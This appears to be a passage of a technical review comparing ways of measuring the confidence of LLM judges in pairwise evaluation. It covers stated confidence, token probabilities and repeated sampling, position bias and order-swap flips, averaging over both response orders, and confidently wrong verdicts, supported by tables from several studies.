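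The bigger problem is that Landesberg doesn't name the model that supplied the log-probabilities. The paper's main judge is GPT-5, which doesn't return them, according to Hsiao. The accuracy also looks too low for GPT-5. The two outer token bins contain most of the pairs, and the implied verdict was right 61% of the time in one and at most 69% in the other. GPT-5's ordinary pairwise verdicts agreed with the reference labels on 81% of a larger set of 7,000 pairs. If a weaker model supplied the token probabilities and GPT-5 supplied the stated confidence, the table compares different judges as well as different measures of confidence.

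Landesberg's explanation is that asking for a probability makes the judge deliberate about its uncertainty. But the judge was instructed to reply with only a single number, so if it deliberated, it must have done so in hidden reasoning. Landesberg also recommends asking directly for a probability rather than for a confidence rating from 1 to 5, but gives no calibration figures for the ratings.

A related experiment gives stronger support for asking judges to state their confidence. Landesberg had a judge score single responses to 500 questions and give a 95% interval around each score. The intervals were too narrow, covering the reference score only 74% of the time. Their width still had a correlation of 0.26 with the quality lost by following the judge's choice, the same as the spread of five repeated scores. Adding an interval roughly doubles the length of a short output, which takes less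 compute than calling the judge five times.

### Graders and repeated sampling

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared stated, token and sampling confidence on more than 22,000 student responses in chemistry and other sciences. Seven models decided whether each response met an item on a marking scheme. The small models had 4 to 20 billion parameters and the large ones 70 to 120 billion.

| Dataset and model size | ECE: stated | ECE: token | ECE: sampling | AUROC: stated | AUROC: token | AUROC: sampling |
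| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RiceChem, small | 0.162 | 0.212 | 0.229 | 0.593 | 0.565 | 0.575 |
| SciEntsBank, small | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.227 | 0.588 | 0.577 | 0.561 |
| Beetle, small | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.264 | 0.570 | 0.557 | 0.571 |
| RiceChem, large | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.218 | 0.612 | 0.644 | 0.563 |
| SciEntsBank, large | 0.121 | 0.215 | 0.198 | 0.639 | 0.657 | 0.550 |
| Beetle, large | 0.156 | 0.262 | 0.249 | 0.635 | 0.618 | 0.539 |

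Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend stated confidence because it has the lowest ECE in every row. The AUROCs of stated and token confidence are much closer, never differing by more than 0.032, and token confidence scores higher for the large models on two of the three datasets.

Most of the ECE advantage therefore seems to come from stated confidence being lower overall. For the large models, accuracy and token ECE add up to about 0.99 on every dataset, which suggests token probabilities of about 0.99 for nearly every verdict. Those probabilities still ranked the verdicts about as well as stated confidence did, so the small differences among the token probabilities carried some information.

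AUROC doesn't settle which measure is more informative either. On SciEntsBank, token confidence had the higher AUROC, but a user who wanted at most 10% errors could have accepted only 20% of the large models' gradings using it, compared with 31% using stated confidence. The difference depends on how many errors have the very highest confidence. Sampling takes five times as many calls but would have let the user accept only 0.4%, because most gradings had five identical votes.

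Sampling looks better in some pairwise tests. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with the majority share of ten runs, using judges that reason before their verdict. On human preferences, stated confidence had the lower ECE for Llama-70B (0.121, against 0.223 for sampling), but sampling had the lower ECE for Qwen-32B (0.065, against 0.194 for stated confidence). The model families may not explain this difference, because the Llama judges named the better response while the Qwen judges scored both.

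Their results also show that an overconfident judge can look better calibrated on an easy benchmark. Llama-70B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.145 on JudgeBench but only 0.045 on RewardBench, where its accuracy was higher and so closer to its stated confidence.

Radharapu and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple model that uses the judge's internal activations to predict whether its verdict is right. On human preferences, the probe's ECE was 0.047 for Llama-70B and 0.077 for Qwen-32B, well below that of stated confidence for both. But it did worse than stated confidence on RewardBench, and it requires labelled verdicts and access to the judge's activations.

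### Hsiao's recipe for better stated confidence

All of these results depend on how the researcher asks for the judge's confidence. Hsiao tested whether adding the overconfidence warning and the true-or-false debate to the prompt would improve stated confidence. The study covers 18 models, ten of which took its main calibration test, judging whether source documents supported 2,700 claims or summaries. In the table below, ECE uses bins with equal numbers of items. The last column gives the effect of the full recipe on balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on true items and on false ones.

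| Judge | ECE, standard prompt | ECE, warning only | ECE, warning and debate | Accuracy change, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.041 | −1.1 |
| o1 | 0.110 | 0.074 | 0.058 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.112 | 0.040 | 0.044 | −2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.059 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.177 | 0.129 | 0.135 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.097 | 0.058 | 0.076 | +0.6 |
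| GPT-5.4 | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.091 | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.091 | 0.042 | 0.033 | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.102 | 0.075 | 0.081 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.131 | 0.119 | 0.112 | −0.3 |

The recipe lowered ECE for every judge. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points for the five older models and rose by 0.7 for the five newer ones. Hsiao calls this difference a generation effect and labels the groups "pre-2025" and "post-2025", although GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both came out in 2025.

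The newer models weren't better calibrated, though. With the standard prompt, mean ECE was 0.113 for the older group and 0.110 for the newer one. With the full recipe, it was 0.067 and 0.079. The newer models were better at following the longer prompt without making more mistakes.

Nearly all of the calibration gain comes from the warning. Adding the debate raised the ECE of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by about 0.02, so a user who only wants calibrated confidence from these two models could skip it and save tokens. The debate mainly helped by making judges use more of the scale and by raising the newer models' accuracy by 0.6 points.

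A warning can lower ECE just by making an overconfident judge state lower confidence, which may not help it find its errors. Hsiao's other measures don't fully resolve this. One of them, spread, rewards a judge for using the whole scale evenly, so a judge that wrote random numbers would get a nearly perfect score. The wording may not suit every judge either, because it includes an extra warning about overconfidence in "False", which has no clear equivalent when a judge chooses between A and B.

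Hsiao could compare stated confidence with log-probabilities on only four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The test used news summaries that experts had rated for consistency, coherence and relevance. Hsiao measured how well each method's scores matched the experts' ranking and how much that match depended on the experts agreeing with each other. Expert disagreement affected G-Eval, the log-probability method, less than stated confidence on the two older models and more on the two newer ones. Stated confidence also matched the experts' ranking more closely with each newer model, while G-Eval's match went up and down.

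This is decent evidence that advice from the GPT-4 era no longer holds for some uses, but it is only indirect evidence about pairwise verdicts. Every judge in the study assessed one response at a time, and Hsiao explicitly excludes pairwise judging. G-Eval's score also measures quality rather than confidence, so beating it doesn't show that a stated number better predicts whether a verdict is right.

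### How the prompt can decide the winner

A token probability depends on all the text before the token. Suppose a researcher uses one prompt to ask a judge only which of two responses about February 2100 is better, and a separate prompt to ask for the better response and a confidence. The judge might write "A" both times, with a probability of 0.70 after the first prompt and 0.95 after the second. To compare token probability with stated confidence, the researcher has to choose one of those probabilities.

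Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much this choice matters. They tested five open-weight models on four question-answering datasets, which gives 20 combinations. Each model answered a question and stated a probability that its answer was right. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, and recomputed the token probability of that same answer after different text. For answers longer than one token, they took the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The gap between the measures is

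gap = score of stated confidence − score of token confidence

where the score is either ECE or AUROC.

| Confidence measure | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token, after the question and "Answer:" | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token, after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers better than token confidence in the second row and worse in the third. Kim and Kang found that changing the text moved the AUROC gap between the two by 0.189 on average, more than the gap's original average size of 0.145. The ECE gap moved by 0.287, compared with an original size of 0.304. Under each metric, the better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the 95% intervals showed a clear winner both before and after the text changed.

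The two mean ECEs for token confidence are almost identical because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. Average token confidence rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the full prompt. Which prompt gives the lower ECE depends heavily on how hard the questions are, since the low average suits a model that is usually wrong and the high average suits one that is usually right.

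Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction to give a short guess. When Kim and Kang added this instruction without mentioning confidence, the average AUROC gap went from 0.153 in favour of stated confidence to 0.019 in favour of token confidence. Researchers who report token probabilities therefore need to give the whole prompt, not just say that it didn't ask for confidence.

The effect may be smaller for judges. When the models chose a lettered option, which is closer to a judge writing "A" or "B", the AUROC gap changed by only 0.043 on average, and which measure did better never changed. The ECE gap changed by at most 0.057 for four of the models, but by 0.148 and 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B on the two datasets tested. The models were not judging other models' responses and did not reason before answering.

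In the pairwise tests by Badshah and colleagues, token confidence led by 0.16 to 0.32 in AUROC in all twelve comparisons, too large a lead for a shift of 0.04 to explain. Landesberg's result is more fragile because the two measures came from separate prompts, so the token probability and the stated probability may refer to different verdicts on some pairs. That would break what Kim and Kang treat as a basic rule, that both measures must describe the same answer.

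### When each measure has done better

Token probability has ranked verdicts better than stated confidence has when open-weight judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters chose between two responses, and for GPT-4-turbo in the tests by Jung and colleagues. It also did better on short factual questions, provided researchers read it in the prompt that produced the answer. Its advantage was small or absent for the graders and for the Mistral-7B judge that Jin and colleagues tested. Token probability is the stronger choice for a user who has log-probabilities and enough labelled verdicts to correct the scale.

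Stated confidence has done better when a user needs a reasonable number without labelled data, because raw token probabilities are often close to 1. It has worked best with capable judges, as the contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 shows, and warning judges about overconfidence has brought their stated confidence closer to their real accuracy. Landesberg's 490 pairs are the main pairwise case where stated confidence also seemed to rank verdicts better than token probability, though the doubt about the model still applies. Claude models and GPT-6 Astra return no log-probabilities, so token probability isn't an option for them.

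Where stated confidence and token probability are both available, a developer can get them from one call by having the judge write its verdict and then a confidence, and recording the probability of the verdict token. Both numbers then describe the same verdict under the same prompt, and a few hundred human labels would usually be enough to reveal a large difference in how well they rank verdicts by reliability. The developer should keep that prompt afterwards, since removing the confidence request could change the token probabilities and make any threshold set on them unreliable.

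## Does high confidence predict that the verdict survives an order swap?

High confidence predicts that the verdict survives an order swap for some judges. JEV and GPT-6 Astra almost never change a confident verdict when the two responses swap positions, but other recent judges often do. For example, of the verdicts that Qwen3.5-27B reversed, 70% had a stated confidence of at least 0.9. Whether a verdict survives depends on how strong the judge's position bias is compared with its preference for one response, and simple arithmetic separates the two.

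### Separating the preference from the slot

The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds. If a judge assigns probability p to a response, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are negative when p is below 0.5, 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.99.

Let q be the judge's preference for a response and b the pull of the first slot. Then

log-odds when the response comes first = q + b

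log-odds when the response comes second = q − b

so q is half the sum of the two log-odds and b is half their difference. A negative b means that the second slot has the pull.

Suppose a judge sees the February pair in both orders. It gives "28" a probability of 0.95 when "28" comes first and 0.30 when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.94 and −0.85, which makes q about 1.05 and b about 1.90. The judge leans towards "28", but its preference for the first slot is stronger, so after the swap it picks "29" with a confidence of 0.70. Someone who ran only the first order would see "28" at 0.95 and could not tell that the verdict flips. The mean probability of "28" over both orders is 0.625.

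In general, a verdict flips when b is larger than q, ignoring their signs.

### When a safe threshold exists

Suppose the bias toward the first slot, b, is the same positive number for every pair. A response that wins from the second slot has won despite that bias, and moving it to the first slot can only help it. A verdict for the second response therefore never flips when the order is swapped, however low the judge's confidence.

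When the judge picks the response in the first slot, the verdict has log-odds of q + b. Swapping the order lowers that response's log-odds by 2b, to q − b. The verdict therefore flips only if its original log-odds were below 2b, so any first-slot verdict with confidence above 1 / (1 + exp(−2b)) survives the swap.

| Pull of the first slot, b | Confidence above which no verdict flips |
| --- | --- |
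| 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.90 | 0.98 |

If b varies from pair to pair, there may be no safe confidence threshold. A verdict at 0.9 flips if the winning slot's pull on that pair is above 1.10, and one at 0.99 flips if it is above 2.30. A strong pull also creates high confidence. A judge with no preference between the responses (q = 0) and a pull of 3 toward the first slot will give whichever response comes first a probability of 0.95. If a judge has many pairs like this, its most confident verdicts will include ones that the slot decided.

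The two equations can't be wrong, because some q and b will fit any two probabilities. But we can test how b varies across many pairs. If b were constant, the judge would choose the same slot in every flip.

### How often confident verdicts flip

The best data come from Li and colleagues, who had JEV and 14 other LLM judges compare 1,850 pairs (1,500 from RewardBench and 350 from JudgeBench) in both orders. JEV returned its label probabilities, while the other judges stated theirs.

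JEV's verdict flipped on 46% of the pairs where its first confidence was below 0.6. The rate fell to 22%, 10% and 1.5% in the next three bins. At 0.9 or above, it was 0.2%, or 3 of 1,293 pairs, and all three flips had a confidence below 0.99. The other 92 flips came from the 557 pairs below 0.9.

The table lists all 15 judges by how many of their flips were confident. The last column counts the flips in which the judge chose the first slot both times, and in the rest it chose the second slot both times.

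| Judge | Flips, RewardBench | Flips, JudgeBench | Flips at 0.9 or above | Flips to the first slot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0 of 23 (0%) | 8 of 23 |
| JEV | 3.7% | 11.1% | 3 of 95 (3%) | 30 of 95 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.7% | 8.0% | 4 of 86 (5%) | 51 of 86 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.1% | 24.9% | 17 of 171 (10%) | 107 of 171 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.7% | 28.3% | 28 of 230 (12%) | 201 of 230 |
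| GPT-5.2 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 10 of 76 (13%) | 48 of 76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 3.1% | 7 of 45 (16%) | 28 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.4% | 8.7% | 18 of 111 (16%) | 64 of 111 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.3% | 34.7% | 52 of 245 (21%) | 107 of 245 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 5.2% | 28 of 87 (32%) | 59 of 87 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4.5% | 22.1% | 48 of 140 (34%) | 37 of 140 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.7% | 26.3% | 80 of 208 (38%) | 180 of 208 |
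| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 12.9% | 40 of 77 (52%) | 30 of 77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.4% | 24.6% | 98 of 152 (64%) | 48 of 152 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.3% | 17.7% | 131 of 187 (70%) | 167 of 187 |

(These figures leave out pairs with an invalid answer in either order. Qwen3.6-27B gave more than 200 of them, so its row is the least reliable.)

A large share of a judge's flips can be confident even if its confident verdicts rarely flip. A judge that states 0.95 for nearly everything will have most of its flips above 0.9, along with most of its stable verdicts. Li and colleagues don't report how many verdicts each of these judges gave at 0.9 or above, but we can calculate the minimum share of confident verdicts that flipped. Qwen3.5-27B had 131 confident flips on 1,850 pairs, so even if it was confident about every pair, at least 7% of its confident verdicts flipped. Its overall flip rate was 10%, so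 high confidence did little to predict whether a verdict would survive the swap. The minimum is 5% for Gemini 3 Flash and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with JEV's measured rate of 0.2%.

The last column shows that b varies for every one of these judges. It is fairly close to constant for Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4.1 mini, where almost nine in ten flips go to the first slot, but the pull toward that slot is stronger for Qwen3.5-27B. Few of GPT-4.1 mini's flips reached 0.9 confidence, so a threshold there would remove most of them, while Qwen3.5-27B would need a much higher threshold.

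Gemini 3 Flash's position bias is harder to correct because its direction depends on the data. On RewardBench, the model chose the first slot in both orders on 39 pairs and the second slot in both orders on 27. On JudgeBench, the counts were 9 and 77. A threshold or correction fitted on one of these benchmarks could easily fail on the other.

JEV's pull also changes direction from pair to pair, so the constant-b argument can't explain why its confident verdicts survive. They seem to survive because strong pulls are rare. Swapping the order moved JEV's confidence by 0.045 on average, with a median of 0.01.

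A judge can choose each slot about equally often and still change its verdict when the order is swapped. GPT-OSS 120B chose the first slot in 48.2% of its JudgeBench verdicts, yet it flipped on a quarter of the pairs. It chose the first slot in both orders on 36 pairs and the second slot in both orders on 48, and these nearly cancel in the overall percentage.

JEV's flips also rarely had high confidence on two other kinds of data. It flipped more often on RM-Bench, where the pairs vary in writing style, but only 16 of its 381 flips on 4,500 pairs had a confidence of 0.9 or more. Li and colleagues also gave JEV 100 prompts with four responses each, rotated so that every response appeared once in every position. JEV chose the same response all four times on 87 prompts. On the other 13, its average confidence over the four rotations was always below 0.56.

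### What a surviving verdict is worth

Since a flip means that one of the two verdicts is wrong, verdicts that survive should be more accurate than verdicts in general. How much more depends on the judge, as we can work out from the share of JudgeBench pairs that each judge got right in both orders:

| Judge | Accuracy in one order | Verdicts that survived | Accuracy of the survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
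| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | 99.1% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 87.1% | 94.8% |
| JEV | 78.6% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.4% | 82.3% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% | 71.7% | 72.9% |

Gemini 3 Flash is less accurate than JEV in one order, but the verdicts that survive the swap are considerably more accurate. The swap is especially useful for Gemini 3 Flash because its stated confidence doesn't flag most of the verdicts that flip. GPT-6 Astra would gain almost nothing from the swap because nearly all of its remaining errors are verdicts it gives in both orders.

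### Flips by margin in typed decision models

Lukassen and colleagues used the distance of a judge's probability from 0.5 on the original prompt to predict whether a change to the prompt would flip the verdict. Their statistical model also accounted for the kind of change, the judge, the source of the question, the lengths of the responses and whether the original verdict was right.

Each extra 0.1 of margin roughly halved the odds of a flip (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.48). A verdict at 0.9 has 0.3 more margin than one at 0.6, so its odds of flipping are about a tenth as high (0.47³). The odds ratio was similar for all eight typed decision models, ranging from 0.39 to 0.52.

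This is good evidence about flips in general, but very little of it concerns order. Of the 12,751 changed prompts each judge received for this analysis, only 439 swapped the responses. About 40% added a note about the identity of one of the assistants, and the rest used other cues, such as invented citations and emotional rewrites. The researchers fitted one slope to all the changes together, so the slope for order swaps alone could be different.

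JEV's results suggest that the flip rate falls more steeply with confidence than an odds ratio of 0.47 per step would predict. In the study by Li and colleagues, 46% of JEV's verdicts with confidence below 0.6 flipped. Four steps at that odds ratio would lower the rate to about 4% in the top bin, but the measured rate was 0.2%. The datasets differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

High confidence also gives limited protection against some of the other cues. Across most of the tests, 30% of verdicts with confidence below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. But an emotional rewrite of the better response flipped about half of the verdicts above 0.9, and adding an invented citation to the better response flipped 14%. These two cues change how the judge rates a response, so they act on q rather than b and can flip a verdict that would survive an order swap.

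### Predicting a flip from a single order

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the cost, so it would help to know in advance which verdicts will flip. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tried to predict this for four small open-weight judges on 534 JudgeBench pairs. The judges wrote brief reasoning, then a confidence score from 0 to 100, then the verdict.

The researchers compared several predictors of whether a verdict would flip, each using only the judge's run on the first order of the responses. One was the logit margin, the gap between the logits of the two verdict labels. Another combined that margin with the judge's stated confidence, the difference in length between the responses, and which response the judge chose. The last was a linear probe on the judge's internal activations just before the verdict token. AUROC here is the chance that a pair whose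 verdict flips gets a higher predicted risk than a pair whose verdict doesn't.

| Judge | Pairs that flipped | AUROC, logit margin | AUROC, combined | AUROC, probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 0.577 | 0.578 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 0.657 | 0.668 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 0.743 | 0.776 | 0.850 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.518 | 0.508 | 0.621 |

The logit margin barely predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts would survive a swap. It was only moderately good for Qwen3-8B, far from the near-perfect separation seen with JEV. Both models are much weaker judges on hard pairs, but reasoning before the verdict probably contributes to the gap too. Reasoning raises token confidence in whichever response it favours, so the logit margin can be just as large when the order of the responses decided the verdict as when the judge has a real preference.

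The margin also did well partly because of which response the judge had picked. When Shaik and colleagues used only pairs where the judge had made the same choice, the margin's AUROC for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.743 to 0.592. This fits the arithmetic above. If a judge tends to favour the first slot, its first-slot verdicts are less likely to survive a swap than its second-slot verdicts, which are fairly safe at any confidence. A developer who knows which way a judge leans should therefore consider both the slot and the confidence.

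The probe did better than the other predictors for all four judges. It also worked on 1,802 MT-Bench comparisons without retraining, with AUROCs of 0.685 to 0.853. By the same bell-curve estimate as before, a developer who swapped only the half of the pairs with the highest predicted risk would catch about 83% of Qwen3-8B's flips using the probe and 72% using the logit margin, compared with 50% for a random half.

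The probe requires access to the judge's activations, so it can't be used with closed models. Training it means running several hundred pairs in both orders, but it requires no human labels because the judge's own verdicts show which pairs flipped. Shaik and colleagues did not measure how many judgments or how much time the probe would save. For judges as small as these, running every pair twice may be easier.

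The verdicts in the first order agreed with JudgeBench's answers on 60% to 69% of the stable pairs, so the judges were wrong on roughly a third of the pairs even when the order made no difference. On the flipping pairs, agreement was 47% to 51%. This is close to 50% because exactly one of the two verdicts on a flipping pair must be right.

### Repeating a prompt is a different test

Sampling confidence is normally measured with the responses in the same order, so every run has the same position bias. In the February example, repeated runs with "28" in the first slot would never reveal the 0.30 in the other order.

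Shaik and colleagues repeated the prompt for 100 of their pairs, and no verdicts changed. Swapping the responses in the same pairs changed 19, 30, 43 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. The judges always wrote their most likely token, so repetition changed nothing, as expected. Sampling at a higher temperature would have produced some disagreement, but the experiment doesn't test whether that disagreement would have predicted which verdicts flip when the responses are swapped.

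*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found the same gap in two judges that developers use in production. Qwen3-8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of a maximum of 1, but its share of verdicts for the first slot was 0.192 away from an even split. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and 0.125. These judges also ran at temperature 0, which makes high repeatability easy to achieve.

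Some judges have the opposite problem. Lukassen and colleagues sent 439 pairs three times, twice in the original order and once with the responses swapped:

| Judge | Changed on a repeat | Changed on a swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity Decider | 0% | 8% |
| JEV | 2% | 10% |
| Clef | 0% | 14% |
| Tev1 | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4% | 7% |
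| Qwen3.8-27B | 9% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9% | 15% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4% | 41% |

Clef and the language model behind it, Qwen3.8-27B, changed about the same share of verdicts after an order swap. But Clef never changed a verdict when the same order was repeated, so all its flips come from the order, while more than half of Qwen3.8-27B's could be chance. The flip rate alone doesn't show this difference. Averaging several runs in one order would make Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts more stable but wouldn't help with Clef's.

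Subtracting the repeat rate from the swap rate slightly underestimates the effect of order, because chance sometimes reverses a change that the swap caused. If order alone would change 20 verdicts in 100 and chance alone would change 10, we would expect two verdicts to change twice and end up where they started. Those two drop out of both counts, so we would expect to see 26 changes rather than 30, and the estimate would be 16 instead of 20.

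A user who relies on sampling confidence can fix most of this without extra runs by taking half of the samples in each order, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4 in 2023. In the February example, the expected share for "28" would fall from 0.95 to 0.625, which reflects the judge's uncertainty much better.

### How the pairs and the prompt change the flip rate

Flip rates for current judges range from about 1% to more than 50%, mostly because some pairs are much closer than others. Norman and colleagues measured 16 judges in the spring of 2026 and found a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Llama-3.3-70B flipped on 8% of MT-Bench pairs and 25% of JudgeBench pairs, and GPT-4o-mini on 13% and 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, probably because JudgeBench pairs have a right answer that strong judges can find, which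 makes q large.

The highest flip rates come from pairs of similar quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four capable models wrote the summaries, each limited to about a tenth of the article's length. With no tie option, the judges flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs.

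The slot a judge favoured depended on the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 1%. When the article came after the summaries, it chose the first slot in both orders on 7% of pairs and the second on 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. So b depends on both the judge and the prompt, and moving one block of text can reverse its sign. Developers who have checked a threshold for flips should check it again after a change like this.

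Zarei and colleagues found that pairs whose verdicts flipped were hardly more similar than pairs whose verdicts held, even though a judge has less reason to prefer either response when the two are alike. On a similarity scale where identical meaning scores 1, flipped pairs averaged 0.876 and stable pairs 0.868. All the summaries were very alike, so there may have been too little variation to show an effect. Still, the result means that a developer can't rely on text similarity to pick out the pairs worth swapping.

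Adding a tie option, a popular remedy, can make verdicts less consistent when the order is swapped. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, complete flips fell from 27% to 13% of pairs, but on another 26% the judge called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other, so the total share of inconsistent pairs rose to 39%. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the tie option, but its flip rate with the article first still rose from 53% to 70% when the prompt offered one.

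Inconsistency did fall when the judge wrote an analysis of the summaries and then compared them separately on each of four criteria, with the option of a tie. In all eight combinations, it was 44% to 65% lower than with the same four-criterion comparison without the analysis or tie option. Much of the improvement came from ties, since the judges called a tie in both orders on more than half of the comparisons. A tie is a reasonable verdict on two near-identical summaries, but Zarei and colleagues had no human labels to confirm these ties.

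### Averaging the two orders

A user who can afford both orders doesn't need to predict flips, because the second call reveals them. The two results can also give a better confidence. Badshah and colleagues average the probability of the same response over both orders:

p̄ = ½ (probability when it comes first + probability when it comes second)

They then turn p̄ into an uncertainty score, the entropy:

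uncertainty = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

The score is 0 when the judge is certain and 0.693 when it is evenly split. For the February pair, the first order alone gives a score of 0.199, which makes the judge look very sure. Averaging the two orders gives p̄ = 0.625 and a score of 0.662, close to the maximum. Entropy always falls as p̄ moves away from 0.5, so it ranks verdicts the same way as using the larger of p̄ and 1 − p̄ as the confidence. Any improvement therefore comes from the averaging.

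Averaging a response's probabilities over the two orders guarantees that every verdict with an averaged confidence above 0.75 survived the swap, whatever the judge and however much b varies. If a verdict flips, each response has a probability of at most 0.5 in one of the orders, so its average can't exceed 0.75. Averaging log-odds gives no such guarantee, since a response with probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.45 would get a confidence of 0.99 even though the verdict flipped.

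An averaged confidence below 0.75 is harder to interpret. A response's probabilities in the two orders average 0.5 whether they are 0.95 and 0.05 or both 0.5. In the first case, the verdict depends mostly on which slot the response is in, and a different prompt might help. In the second, the judge has no preference. Keeping both probabilities lets a developer tell these cases apart.

The gains in predicting human labels are real but uneven. In the tests by Badshah and colleagues, averaging raised AUROC in all twelve combinations of judge and benchmark:

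| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.658 → 0.685 | 0.727 → 0.744 | 0.709 → 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.704 → 0.777 | 0.739 → 0.809 | 0.697 → 0.744 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.706 → 0.729 | 0.799 → 0.822 | 0.732 → 0.742 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.741 → 0.744 | 0.752 → 0.761 | 0.735 → 0.736 |

The mean gain is 0.025. Qwen2.5-14B gained by far the most, and Llama-3.1-70B gained almost nothing despite twice the number of calls. Accuracy also rose, by 0.1 to 5 points.

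The results from Li and colleagues suggest that averaging helps judges that flip while confident. It raised the AUROC from 0.692 to 0.833 for Qwen3.5-27B, from 0.770 to 0.864 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0.817 to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The AUROC fell very slightly for GPT-6 Astra and JEV, whose confidence was already low on nearly all the verdicts that flipped.

Averaging does much less for accuracy. After correcting for the number of judges they tested, Li and colleagues found a clear improvement only for Gemini 3 Flash, which gained 6.1 points on 270 JudgeBench pairs. Lukassen and colleagues found changes of −0.2 to +3.8 points for the typed decision models, and only Tev1's gain clearly exceeded noise. This makes sense because when a verdict flips with the order, the judge can't reliably tell the two responses apart, and averaging still produces a choice between them. The main benefit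 of averaging is that it marks such pairs as doubtful.

For a judge like JEV, swapping only the low-confidence pairs saves calls and still catches most flips. Running the second order only for verdicts with confidence below 0.9 would have taken 557 extra calls instead of 1,850 and caught 92 of the 95 flips. The same rule would have caught only 37 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77 flips and 56 of Qwen3.5-27B's 187. A developer can check whether the rule suits their judge, without any labels, by running a few hundred pairs in both orders and counting how many of the flips had a first verdict with confidence of 0.9 or higher.

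## When are judges confident and wrong?

A judge is confidently wrong when something leads it to strongly favour the worse response in either position. The cause can be an elaborate writing style or the judge's own mistake about a fact. Swapping the order of the responses can't expose such errors, and other judges often make them too. In one study, three other LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on JEV's most confident errors.

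### How a bias turns into confidence

Confidence measures how strongly a judge leans towards a response, whatever the reason. Averaging over both orders removes the pull of a slot, but a bias towards some feature of the response, such as its style, moves with the response and stays in the average. The preference q from the order-swap arithmetic therefore has two parts:

q = v + s

Here v is the log-odds that the judge would give the response on its merits, and s is the pull of its style.

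Suppose a judge would give "29", the wrong answer to the February question, a probability of 0.27 on its merits, which is a log-odds of −1.0. Someone then rewrites that answer with headings and a long explanation, and the new style raises the log-odds by 3.2 to 2.2. The judge now picks "29" with a confidence of 0.90, and does so in both orders if it has no position bias. A judge that has never learned the rule about century years would pick "29" even without the change in style, because its v already favours that answer.

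### How many errors are confident

Judges differ a lot in how many of their errors carry high confidence. These figures from Li and colleagues count verdicts in a single order:

| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy | Share of its errors at 0.9 or above | Error rate at 0.9 or above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JEV, RewardBench | 92.5% | 21% | 2.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, RewardBench | 92.5% | 41% | 3.5% |
| JEV, JudgeBench | 78.6% | 12% | 6.5% |
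| GPT-6 Astra, JudgeBench | 93.1% | 25% | 2.0% |

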